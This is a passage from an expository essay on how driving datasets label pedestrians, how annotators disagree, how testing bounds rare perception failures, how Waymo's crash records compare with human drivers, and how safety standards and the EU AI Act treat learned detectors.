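Other datasets place the boundary differently. *InfraParis* (Franchi, Hariat and colleagues, 2023) describes 7,301 annotated images from in and around Paris, with classes taken from Cityscapes, an older and widely used dataset. The "person" class covers people who are walking, standing or sitting, while "rider" covers those using some device to cover a distance, including people on skateboards, scooters, rollerblades or horses, or in wheelchairs.

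The nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, has separate detailed classes for wheelchairs, pushchairs and "personal mobility" devices. Its detection benchmark merges adults, children, construction workers and police officers into "pedestrian", but the class list given by Caesar (2020), in *nuScenes*, turns those three classes into "void", which means that the benchmark leaves them out. The company that annotated nuScenes, Scale AI, groups people differently in its general instructions. In Scale AI's *Private Docs Introduction*, someone in a wheelchair is a "pedestrian with object", as is someone pushing a bicycle or standing on a skateboard. (Skateboarders also appear there under "wheeled pedestrian". The two classes may be alternatives for customers to choose from, but a project that used both would have two correct labels for the same person.)

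The *Mixed Signals* dataset (Luo, 2025) limits "pedestrian" to people travelling on foot and puts hoverboards, electric scooters and Segways in a class of small personal vehicles.

| Person in the image | One label | A conflicting label |
|---|---|---|
| Riding a skateboard | Pedestrian (Waymo) | Rider (InfraParis) |
| Sitting in a wheelchair | Pedestrian with object (Scale AI) | Rider (InfraParis), or left out (nuScenes benchmark) |
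| Pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian, excluding the bicycle (Waymo) | Pedestrian, including the bicycle (Scale AI) |

Each team could defend its choice, so it would be odd to call these conflicts errors, but they cause trouble when somebody reuses the labels. A network trained on Waymo to mark skateboarders as pedestrians would lose points on InfraParis for doing so. In the InfraParis detection task, annotators boxed only the class "person", so a wheelchair user isn't among the people a detector is supposed to find. A detector could miss every wheelchair in nuScenes without any effect on its benchmark score, so a safety engineer who read only the scores would have no reason to suspect the problem.

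Some labels follow a convention instead of describing what is in the image. Cityscapes' *dataset overview* states that foreground objects never have holes, so annotators label the sky between the leaves of a tree as tree, and whatever they can see through a car window as car. A network that recognised those patches of sky as sky would score worse. In nuScenes, every object must have a front, including traffic cones. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that the team defined the front of a cone as the side facing the road the car is on, and corrected labels that broke this convention.

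### One foot on the ground

Adding rules doesn't remove the borderline cases. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024), a study by a data-quality company and Offenburg University, describes one attempt to distinguish pedestrians from riders.

Labelling guidelines usually class people who walk or stand as pedestrians, and people riding a bicycle or scooter as riders. Someone pushing a bicycle is therefore a pedestrian. But a cyclist sitting on a bicycle at a red light is neither walking nor riding. Because this is so common, many guidelines add that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

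The new rule settles how to label a cyclist waiting at a red light, but the result is a little strange because the cyclist turns from a pedestrian into a rider when the light changes. Under the same rule, someone on a kick scooter changes class with every push. The InfraParis rule classifies the waiting cyclist differently, because it counts people standing next to a bicycle as persons only if both legs are on the same side of it.

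The rule also depends on the position of a foot, which the image may not show clearly. Schwirten and colleagues print photographs in which the foot is barely visible, or in which nobody could tell whether it touches the ground. The guideline could add, for example, that a person is a rider unless both legs are visible, but annotators would then have to decide whether a dark smudge below the knee counts as a visible leg.

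Schwirten and colleagues conclude that no finite set of rules can cover every imaginable case, much as Waismann's idea of open texture would suggest. That seems slightly too strong, because "When in doubt, label it a pedestrian" is a finite rule that gives every annotator an answer. But annotators don't all have doubts about the same pictures, so their labels would still differ. They also make more mistakes as the guideline gets longer, because they can't remember all of it. A perception expert at a data-annotation company, interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), complained that annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages to understand what to do.

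### Measuring how much annotators disagree

Schwirten and colleagues use a score for how ambiguous an object is. Several annotators look at it and answer whether it is a human being, with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Write *n* for the number of answers, and *n*_yes and *n*_? for the number of "yes" and "cannot tell" answers. The ambiguity is

*α* = 1 − *γ* · 2 |*n*_yes/(*n* − *n*_?) − 1/2|, where *γ* = 1 − *n*_?/*n*,

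and *α* is 1 if everybody answers "cannot tell".

The fraction is the share of "yes" among the definite answers. Twice its distance from one half is 0 when those answers split evenly and 1 when they all agree. The factor *γ* reduces this measure of agreement when many people can't tell.

Suppose six of ten annotators answer "yes", three "no" and one "cannot tell". The share of "yes" among the nine definite answers is 6/9, or 0.667, which is 0.167 from one half. Doubling that gives 0.333, and multiplying by *γ* = 0.9 gives 0.30, so the ambiguity is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. In their main experiment, Schwirten and colleagues removed objects that scored 0.65 or more, so they would have removed this one.

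| Yes | No | Cannot tell | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

Two objects in the table score 0.70 for different reasons. Annotators contradict each other about one, while nobody disagrees about the other but most people can't see enough to answer. The score also doesn't capture the disputes in the guidelines, because it covers only whether something is human. Ten annotators could all agree that a skateboarder is human, giving a score of 0, but split evenly on whether the skateboarder is a pedestrian.

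### Training without the doubtful examples

The experiment used EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes for comparing pedestrian detectors. Its published labels don't record who disagreed. Schwirten and colleagues used a model to predict how annotators would have answered instead of paying people to label everything again. They calculated each object's ambiguity from these predictions, then trained one detector on all the data and another without the objects whose ambiguity score was at least 0.65.

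The detector trained without the doubtful objects had higher precision, the share of its detections that really are people. Its recall, the share of people it finds, fell slightly, with the largest drop on a test set of people with 40 to 80 percent of the body hidden. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose. Inspecting the errors confirmed that doubtful training examples had contributed to false alarms.

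A detector can improve its F1 score while missing more people. F1 is 2*T*/(2*T* + *A* + *M*), where *T* is the number of people found, *A* the number of false alarms and *M* the number of people missed. Suppose a street contains 1,000 people. One detector finds 900 of them and raises 200 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.857. Another finds 880 and raises 80 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.898. The second has the better score but misses 20 more people. F1 weights false alarms and misses equally, although braking for a shadow usually does less harm than driving into someone.

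Recall fell because removing the ambiguous examples removed a disproportionate number of people who were mostly hidden. Objects are often ambiguous because something hides them, and those more than 80 percent hidden were most common at an ambiguity of about 0.79, well above the cut-off. A braking system needs such examples, because a child stepping out from between parked cars is mostly hidden at first. Schwirten and colleagues recognise this danger and advise developers to check what they are removing and to compensate by collecting or generating other examples.

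Removing doubtful objects from the test set improved every measure for both detectors. The detectors hadn't changed, so a company could raise its published score this way without making any car safer. It is fair to ask whether a detector should lose as many points for missing a grey blur as for missing a person in plain view, but reporting scores for doubtful and clear objects separately would be more informative than deleting the doubtful ones.

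### Mistakes, missing information and unsettled boundaries

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the image doesn't contain enough information, or because nobody has settled where the concept ends. Each cause needs a different remedy.

The best recent evidence on labelling mistakes comes from Saeeda and colleagues, who interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes and sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types. Annotators get tired, confuse vans with trucks, or approve whatever label a tool suggests. One interviewee described whole groups of objects, such as red cars, that people had systematically mislabelled. Such errors are worse than random ones, because a network can learn them as if they were part of the concept. Another project's list of classes came from the United States and had no entry for trams.

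These interviews show what goes wrong but not how often. One interviewee recalled that annotation companies aimed for 95 percent accuracy and checked it entirely by hand. If 5 percent of the labels in a test set were wrong, a perfect detector would score only 95 percent, and one that had learned the annotators' mistakes could score higher. A second check catches many such errors. Scale AI labelled nuScenes and carried out several rounds of checks that Fong and colleagues call "undocumented". The nuScenes team then did its own check of the class, size and position of every labelled object. It also watched videos of the labelled scenes and found several objects that nobody had marked.

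More checking does little when the image lacks information. A distant grey shape in a blurred photograph either was or wasn't a person, but ten careful annotators with only that photograph can only guess. They need other evidence, such as the next few seconds of video, which may show the shape walking closer or show that it is a bin.

People who can clearly see a skateboarder in bright sunlight may still disagree about whether to label them a pedestrian. Neither a better camera nor a more careful annotator would help, because the disagreement is about what the word "pedestrian" means, so somebody has to make a rule. One of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described a project in which it was unclear whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant.

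A team can often find the cause of a disagreement between annotators by changing one thing at a time. If the annotators agree after looking again, one of them probably made a mistake. If they agree only after seeing more of the video, the image lacked information. If they still disagree until a sentence is added to the guideline, the concept's boundary was unsettled. Most methods for training on unreliable labels don't distinguish between these causes. As Schwirten and colleagues point out, researchers who write about "label noise" usually assume that a true label can be found in the data and that any other answer is an error.

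Instead of choosing one answer, a team can keep all of them. Schwirten and colleagues trace the use of neural networks for this to work published in 2017. With six "yes" and three "no" answers, a majority vote gives the same label as nine "yes" answers. If the network trains on the share *p* = 0.67 instead, and *q* is the score it outputs, the usual loss is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

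which is smallest when *q* = *p*. The network then learns to output about 0.67 for such objects, and the car can drive more cautiously. Few datasets include the individual answers, however, so researchers often have to estimate the spread from something else.

Even a correct spread needs interpretation. For the grey shape, 0.67 is a rough estimate of the probability that a person is there, so it makes sense for the car to slow down accordingly. For the skateboarder, 0.67 is the share of annotators who would use the word "pedestrian". A person is certainly there, so the car should be fully cautious whatever the annotators call them.

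### Giving the reasons for a rule

Some of the interviewers have since proposed a way to write better guidelines. In *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025) present a template in which every rule has a situation that triggers it, an action for the annotator, a reason and a test of whether the annotator has followed it.

Their example is an emergency braking system for cities. It distinguishes pedestrians from riders because scooters are faster than walkers and the car has to brake earlier for them. Someone in a wheelchair counts as a rider but gets an extra "wheelchair" tag, because wheelchairs are slower than the other vehicles in that class. Annotators ignore reflections in shop windows because reacting to them would make the car brake unnecessarily.

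Knowing the reasons for the rules helps annotators label cases that the rules don't mention. An annotator who knows only that people on bicycles, electric scooters and skateboards count as riders may hesitate over someone on a hoverboard, but can work out the right class if they also know that the classes are there to predict speed. Annotators told one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees that they would do better work if they knew what the labels were for.

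The right label can also depend on its purpose. If a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, Peng and colleagues want a box around the whole estimated body, down to where the feet should be, because the software that predicts the person's path needs it. Waymo wants its camera boxes to cover only the visible parts. An annotator who followed one project's rule on the other would label partly hidden pedestrians incorrectly.

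Peng and colleagues also want every batch of labels to carry the version number of the guideline that annotators used. If version 2.0 moves wheelchair users from one class to another, a label that was right under version 1.0 can become wrong, and the team can use the version numbers to find the images it needs to relabel.

The proposal has had little testing. The braking example is a simplified demonstration, and the evidence that the template prevents errors comes from the researchers' own comparison of its fields with the 18 error types. The template's tests of correctness can also be circular. One sample test requires a box to overlap almost perfectly with the "ground truth", which the annotators are supposed to produce. In practice, the box would have to be compared with a reviewer's.

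Still, a guideline of this sort can reasonably be called a specification, though not of the network. It specifies what annotators should do, and a reviewer can check their labels against it. It can use words like "foot" and "wheelchair" without defining them in pixels because it is written for people.

### Labels that something outside the image can check

Barzamini and Rahimi use malignant lung tumours as an example of a concept that is hard to specify. The tumours vary in shape, size and density, and nobody can describe their appearance on a scan in a way that includes every malignant tumour and excludes every benign one. In that respect "malignant tumour" is like "pedestrian", but doctors can check whether a tumour is malignant by examining a tissue sample under a microscope. They can therefore find out that a label is false even if ten radiologists agreed on it. A network trained on biopsy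 results, rather than on radiologists' opinions, might also learn to recognise signs that radiologists overlook.

Biopsies are fallible because the needle can miss the tumour and pathologists sometimes disagree about what they see. Doctors also take biopsies mainly from patients who already worry them, so the scans with biopsy-checked labels aren't a representative sample of all scans. Even so, a biopsy result is evidence about the patient that doesn't come from the image.

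Driving datasets have a partial equivalent in lidar and radar, which can confirm that an object is there and measure its distance. In nuScenes, annotators also mark objects that these sensors detected but the camera could not see. Fong and colleagues consider this unfair to detectors that use only a camera. The label correctly describes the street, but no function of the camera image could reliably produce it. The team also deleted boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, since these probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. A person who is visible in the photograph but too far away for the other sensors may therefore have no label.

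A label for a tumour, or for a shape that may or may not be a person, is correct if it is true, and agreement among annotators is only evidence that it is. A label for the handbag, the front of a traffic cone or the sky between the leaves is correct if it follows the guideline, which may suit its purpose badly but can't be false. When a hoverboard first appears and the guideline neither mentions such things nor gives a reason that would cover them, no label is correct until somebody makes a rule.

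The most important label for a braking system is whether a living person is in front of the car. That label is true or false regardless of how anyone defines "pedestrian", and later video frames and other sensors can often settle which. A team could label that fact separately, check it as thoroughly as possible, and use the guideline only to classify the person as walking or riding. A detector trained and scored on the first label would then have to find wheelchair users and skateboarders under any of these guidelines.

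## Whether testing can bound the risk of rare failures

If a team labels each test case by whether a living person is in front of the car, it can count how often its detector misses one. The labels must be trustworthy, but the team does not need to define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A regulator might accept a long enough test with no misses in place of a proof. The required length depends on how rare misses have to be.

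### The 3/*n* bound

Let *p* be the unknown probability that the detector misses the person in a randomly chosen encounter. The probability that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still credible after such a record, set this probability to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* encounters without a miss, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that a detector with a higher miss rate would pass the test less than 5 percent of the time.

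Suppose a regulator tolerates one missed pedestrian per million encounters. The team then needs about three million independent, labelled encounters with no misses. If the detector misses one pedestrian, the team needs about 4.7 million encounters, and if it misses two, about 6.3 million. Even a detector that misses only one pedestrian in ten million has a 26 percent chance of at least one miss in three million encounters, which would make the longer test necessary.

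Unlike the learning bound, this calculation does not depend on how many rules the network could have learned, because the team tests a single network chosen before testing began. A network with 138 million parameters needs no more test cases than one with a hundred, and no one has to understand how the network works. This seems to be the best argument for relying on tests.

### Frames are not encounters

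A camera that records 30 frames a second produces three million frames in about 28 hours, but those frames are not independent trials. A pedestrian who stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 frames, wearing the same coat in front of the same wall. If the detector misses her in one frame because the coat matches the wall, it will probably miss her in the next. In the extreme case, it gets all 300 frames right or all 300 wrong. Three million frames then amount to 10,000 independent trials, and the bound is one miss in about 3,300 encounters, 300 times weaker than if every frame were independent.

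Counting encounters instead of frames removes most, but not all, of this problem, since a thousand people filmed on one foggy morning were all in the same fog. Successive miles of driving may not be independent either. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) develops a way to calculate, under cautious assumptions, how much confidence in the software's reliability an assessor can keep if they suspect such dependence.

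### Rare conditions and new software

Like the learning bound, the 3/*n* bound holds only for encounters drawn from the same source as the test, so a test with no misses in Phoenix does not bound the miss rate in snow. The bound is also much weaker for rare cases. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a person lying in the road. Three million encounters then include about 300 such cases, and detecting all of them shows only that the detector misses fewer than 1 percent of people lying in the road.

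Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, advise developers to look for cases that are likely to expose faults, such as combinations of conditions missing from the existing test set. When they tried this on a stop-sign detector and a network that finds railway tracks, measured performance fell, as intended. This finds faults better than random sampling does, but the 3/*n* bound no longer applies, because the cases are not a random sample of what the system will encounter in use. A team that wants to find faults and also estimate how often they occur needs a separate test set for each purpose.

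Retraining can also change the network's answer on any image. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore requires test evidence to come from the software version that the claim is about, with some road testing for every version. On a strict reading, the team must repeat the test of three million encounters after each update, although it can reuse the recordings if it has not tuned the new version to them.

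Engineers can reduce the amount of testing needed by using Bayesian methods, which start with how confident engineers already are in a system's safety and update that confidence as evidence comes in. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) show in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that prior knowledge can substantially reduce testing if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before it reaches the road.

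*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) calculates how far an old version's driving record can help show, with 95 percent confidence, that a new version causes at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the paper's assumptions, about 69 million miles without a death in the old version are enough if engineers are certain that the new one is no worse. If they are only 99 percent sure, the new version must also drive about 19 million miles without a death. With conventional code, engineers can at least check the changed lines against a specification, but it is hard to see what would make anyone 99 percent sure that a retrained network is nowhere worse.

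### The floor set by wrong labels

Annotation companies have aimed for 95 percent accuracy. Even if only 0.1 percent of the labels in a test set of three million were wrong, a perfect detector would disagree with about 3,000 of them. A detector that is wrong once in a million cases would change that number by about three. Chance typically moves the number of wrong labels by about 55 in either direction, so the team could not tell this detector from a perfect one.

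More generally, let *η* be the share of wrong labels, *e* the detector's true error rate and *d* the rate at which the detector and the labels disagree. When the only answers are yes and no, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. It follows that

|*d* − *η*| ≤ *e* ≤ *d* + *η*.

With *η* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.001, the true error rate *e* could be anywhere from zero to 0.002, which is 2,000 times the target. If the detector agrees perfectly with the labels (*d* = 0), it has reproduced every mistake in them, so *e* = *η*, a thousand times the error rate the regulator allows.

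The team can do better by re-examining the 3,000 disagreements using video and lidar. One person could do this in a few days. It would find every case in which only the detector or only the label is wrong, but not the people whom both the detector and the annotators missed. Someone in dark clothes at night is hard for both to see, and the network may have learned from similar labels to ignore such people. Shared misses would be negligible, at about one in a billion, only if annotators and detectors made mistakes independently. If annotators overlook half of the people the detector misses, the measured miss rate is half the true one. These encounters may also be absent from the test, since a team that relies on annotators to find pedestrians counts only those somebody noticed.

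### From missed images to risk on the road

Even a correct error rate per image is not a risk per kilometre, because a car does not act on one image at a time. Si, Krini and colleagues, in *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, give the example of a detector that finds a person in 90.2 percent of frames. (The figure is really an average precision, a summary score for detectors, which they treat as a probability.) If the software accepts a person who appears in at least two of three frames, the probability of success is

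0.902³ + 3 × 0.902² × 0.098 ≈ 0.973.

The improvement to 97.3 percent assumes that the three frames are independent. If the same coat causes the same miss in all three, the figure stays at 90.2 percent. On a real street, it will usually fall between the two.

A camera and a lidar that each miss one person in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million if their failures were independent. If the lidar instead misses 5 percent of the people the camera misses, perhaps because a van hides them from both, the joint rate is one in 20,000. A team could show very high reliability by testing each sensor separately on a few thousand encounters, but only if it could also show that the sensors rarely fail together, which takes a large test of its own.

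Distance matters too. Si and colleagues put the braking distance at 10 metres for a car travelling at 30 km/h and 29 metres at 50 km/h, and suggest scoring detectors separately for people 10 to 20 and 30 to 50 metres away. A simple measure of this type gives each pedestrian *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for how much a miss would matter. Let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the detector misses that person and 0 otherwise. Then

weighted miss rate = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

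Suppose a test contains 200 people within 30 metres, each with weight 1, and 800 people further away, each with weight 0.1. The weights add up to 280. A detector that misses ten distant people has a weighted miss rate of 1/280, or 0.4 percent, while one that misses ten nearby people has a rate of 10/280, or 3.6 percent. Without weights, both have a miss rate of 1 percent.

Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, propose a stricter version of this idea. A detector may miss some distant pedestrians, but it must detect every pedestrian who matters for safety. They tested a network on 1,196 simulated pedestrians between 2 and 120 metres away, and the overlap between its outlines and the true ones fell steadily with distance. By adjusting how much overlap counts as a detection, they found a setting at which the network detected everyone within a certain distance.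 Since they chose this setting using the test images, the result is not an independent test. Even an independent test in which the network detected all 1,196 pedestrians would only bound the miss rate at about one in 400.

Distance is also only a rough guide to danger, because someone 20 metres away may be walking away from the road while someone 40 metres away is about to run across it. Lyssenko and colleagues mention an alternative that counts an error only if it changes the car's planned actions, but calculating this requires the complete driving software.

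To estimate road risk, engineers would have to multiply several rates. Suppose a car has two encounters per kilometre, one encounter in 10,000 would end in a collision unless the car braked, and the perception software fails in one encounter in a million. If the software is equally likely to fail in dangerous encounters and in others, the car hits someone once every five billion kilometres. But a child who runs out from between parked cars is in more danger and harder to see. If the software fails 100 times as often in dangerous encounters, the car hits someone once every 50 million kilometres, although the software's average failure rate is almost the same.

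### Counting crashes instead

Counting crashes avoids these multiplications because it measures the result directly. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles this would take. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*n* bound, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected, and the same fleet would need about 400 years. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven 1.3 million miles. The report concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release.

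Google's project became Waymo, whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page. That is close to the 275 million miles in the test Kalra and Paddock described, but it does not complete the test because the total combines many versions of the software. Injuries are common enough to compare, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes.

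| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The Waymo figures come from crash reports that federal rules require, and include crashes that were other people's fault. The figures for human drivers come from police records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and are weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because people do not report every crash, Waymo's analysts assume that 32 percent of human injury crashes are missing from the records. This assumption is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

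Waymo reports 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93. Because the count is small, its 95 percent interval is wide, from about 3 to 14. If the figure of 93 were exact, the reduction would lie between about 85 and 97 percent.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide the best independent check in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million miles, 0.32 times the rate for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

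This study does not settle the risk to pedestrians. It found only one police-reportable crash in which a driverless Waymo car and a pedestrian made contact, so the interval for the ratio is wide, from 0.03 to 1.69. For cyclists, the ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69.

The choice of human benchmark also matters more for pedestrians. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found in police records, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles, not 93. Their rate covers whole urban areas, including suburbs where few people walk, and doesn't adjust for unreported crashes, so it is probably too low for the streets where Waymo drives. Against 23, Waymo's 7 crashes would still be a reduction of about 70 percent, but the interval would run from roughly 37 to 88 percent.

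### What critics say about the comparisons

Koopman (2025), a specialist in self-driving car safety, objects in the post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate the evidence from earlier miles. He adds that human crash rates vary with many factors, which gives companies an incentive to choose a flattering benchmark, and that a good average can hide negligent driving or a shift of risk from one group to another. Waymo answers the point about updates by saying that recent miles make up most of the total and that it assesses each new release separately. That is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but a fault in last week's update would hardly show in a total of 271 million miles.

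Many driverless cars also crash with nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes above a certain severity from all companies that report to the federal regulator. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the driverless crashes and 66 percent of the human ones. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on having passengers, fell by about as much as injuries did. Empty seats also do not explain the low number of injured pedestrians.

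Some of the human drivers were in old cars, which could make the comparison too easy. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a stricter comparison using insurance data, in which injury claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 90 percent lower than for recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

These records are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people per mile than human drivers would have on the same streets. The cars' software relies on networks trained on labelled data, and nobody gave it a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A car can therefore drive more safely than people do without a complete definition, at least in these places. Other companies do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate comparable rates, so the evidence covers only Waymo, not learned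 perception in general.

### Perception alone and new cities

Crash records are weak evidence of how often the perception software makes mistakes. The cars also use lidar and radar, and can get advice from a person in a control room. Cautious planning software can make up for a late detection, so the crash rate can be low even if the perception software misses many pedestrians. Crashes can also happen when perception works perfectly. Teoh and colleagues counted 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, and the Waymo car was in front in 13 of them.

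The operator of a large fleet could measure its cars' perception more directly. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week, so if they met only one pedestrian per mile, they would have three million encounters within a few weeks. Kalra and Paddock's problem of collecting enough driving is now much smaller for such a company. Someone would still have to establish whether a person was there each time, without relying on the car's own software.

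An early clean record in a new city is weak evidence of safety, because the 3/*n* bound is still high when *n* is small. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries for three areas, but their mileages are very different, so the bounds are too.

| Area | Miles without a serious-injury crash | Upper bound per million miles (3/*n*) | Human drivers per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
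| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The bound is well below the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, so the cars could cause serious injuries at a higher rate than human drivers in Atlanta despite their clean record there. Results from the other cities make this unlikely, but how unlikely depends on how similar Atlanta is to them. None of Waymo's cities in this comparison gets much snow, so they provide hardly any evidence about driving in Minneapolis in January. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo does not yet operate.

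A self-driving car company can limit the danger by starting with few cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a policy called confidence bootstrapping, in which the company expands its service in stages. At each stage, it uses the miles driven so far to calculate a cautious lower bound on the probability of operating without a failure for a limited period ahead. The first stage has the fewest cars but also the least local evidence, and the people on those streets bear the risk while the company collects that evidence.

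## What safety standards, safety cases and accidents show

Companies already sell cars with learned pedestrian detectors, so regulators and standards bodies can't wait for a definition of "pedestrian". They ask for a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable and, increasingly, for written requirements on the data.

### What the rules ask for

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a detector can work as designed and still miss someone because it isn't good enough at its task. ISO 21448, published in 2022 and usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers this kind of danger.

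*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, based on a draft of the standard. Engineers write requirements and look for scenarios in which the intended function could hurt someone. They test the system on the known dangerous scenarios, then search for unlisted ones and add any they find to the list. They stop when they judge that the system is unlikely enough to meet an unknown scenario that makes it dangerous. The standard therefore allows for a list of scenarios that will never be complete, which a specification in the sense of ISO 26262 could not do. It doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Borg and colleagues point out that each company has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it suffices.

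ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds detail for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, write requirements for the component's datasets, check the datasets against them, and combine the results in a safety argument. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues when an industry wants guidance before a full standard is ready.

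Aviation is moving in the same direction. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes an approach called learning assurance in guidance it updated in 2024. Applicants define the conditions in which the learned component will operate, then show that their data are complete and representative for those conditions. In November 2025 the agency proposed turning this approach into formal rules and guidance. SAE and EUROCAE, the standards bodies behind much of aviation's software guidance, began joint work in 2019 on a development process for machine learning. The document, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, was still a draft in 2025.

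The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on datasets. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems. Davenport (2025), who convenes the European standards group for this article, quotes its main requirement in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. For the system's intended purpose, the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the same criteria to the labels.

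The qualification matters a lot. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits it and describes a requirement for datasets to be free of errors, which probably no large collection of street scenes could meet. The reference to an intended purpose also matters, because it lets people compare the dataset with something outside it.

Article 10 does not apply to anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards are late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them will be covered only if their designs change significantly.

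Even in 2028, Article 10 will not directly govern a car's pedestrian detector. The Act lists cars and aircraft in Section B of its list of products, and most of its requirements do not apply to products in that section. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes rules for these industries. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the July regulation extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law and also moved machinery into Section B. Machinery makers will face equivalent requirements under their own law by August 2028. For cars, the duty to take Article 10 into account leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom.

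### Tracing a requirement through a safety case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so the one by Borg and colleagues is unusually useful. They built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, and released its code, data and safety argument. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that divides the argument for a learned component into six stages and requires 34 documents and other items of evidence.

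When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks. Borg and colleagues call these checks a safety cage and added them mainly to stop the car from braking for things that aren't people.

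The table follows one requirement down to a test result.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Machine-learning requirement | Identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios when the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds |
| Performance requirement | Miss at most 7% within 50 metres |
| Data requirements | Include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain; show a single pedestrian in each image that contains any |
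| Test result | 3.2% missed within 50 metres |

The system requirement allows no exceptions, but the performance requirement allows the network to miss 7 percent of images, or about one in 14. Missing one image does not necessarily lead to a collision, because a person normally appears in many images before one. But the 7 percent figure does not follow from the system requirement. A companion requirement for 93 percent accuracy comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team then checked that figure in its own simulator. Neither figure comes from a calculation of how many collisions would be tolerable.

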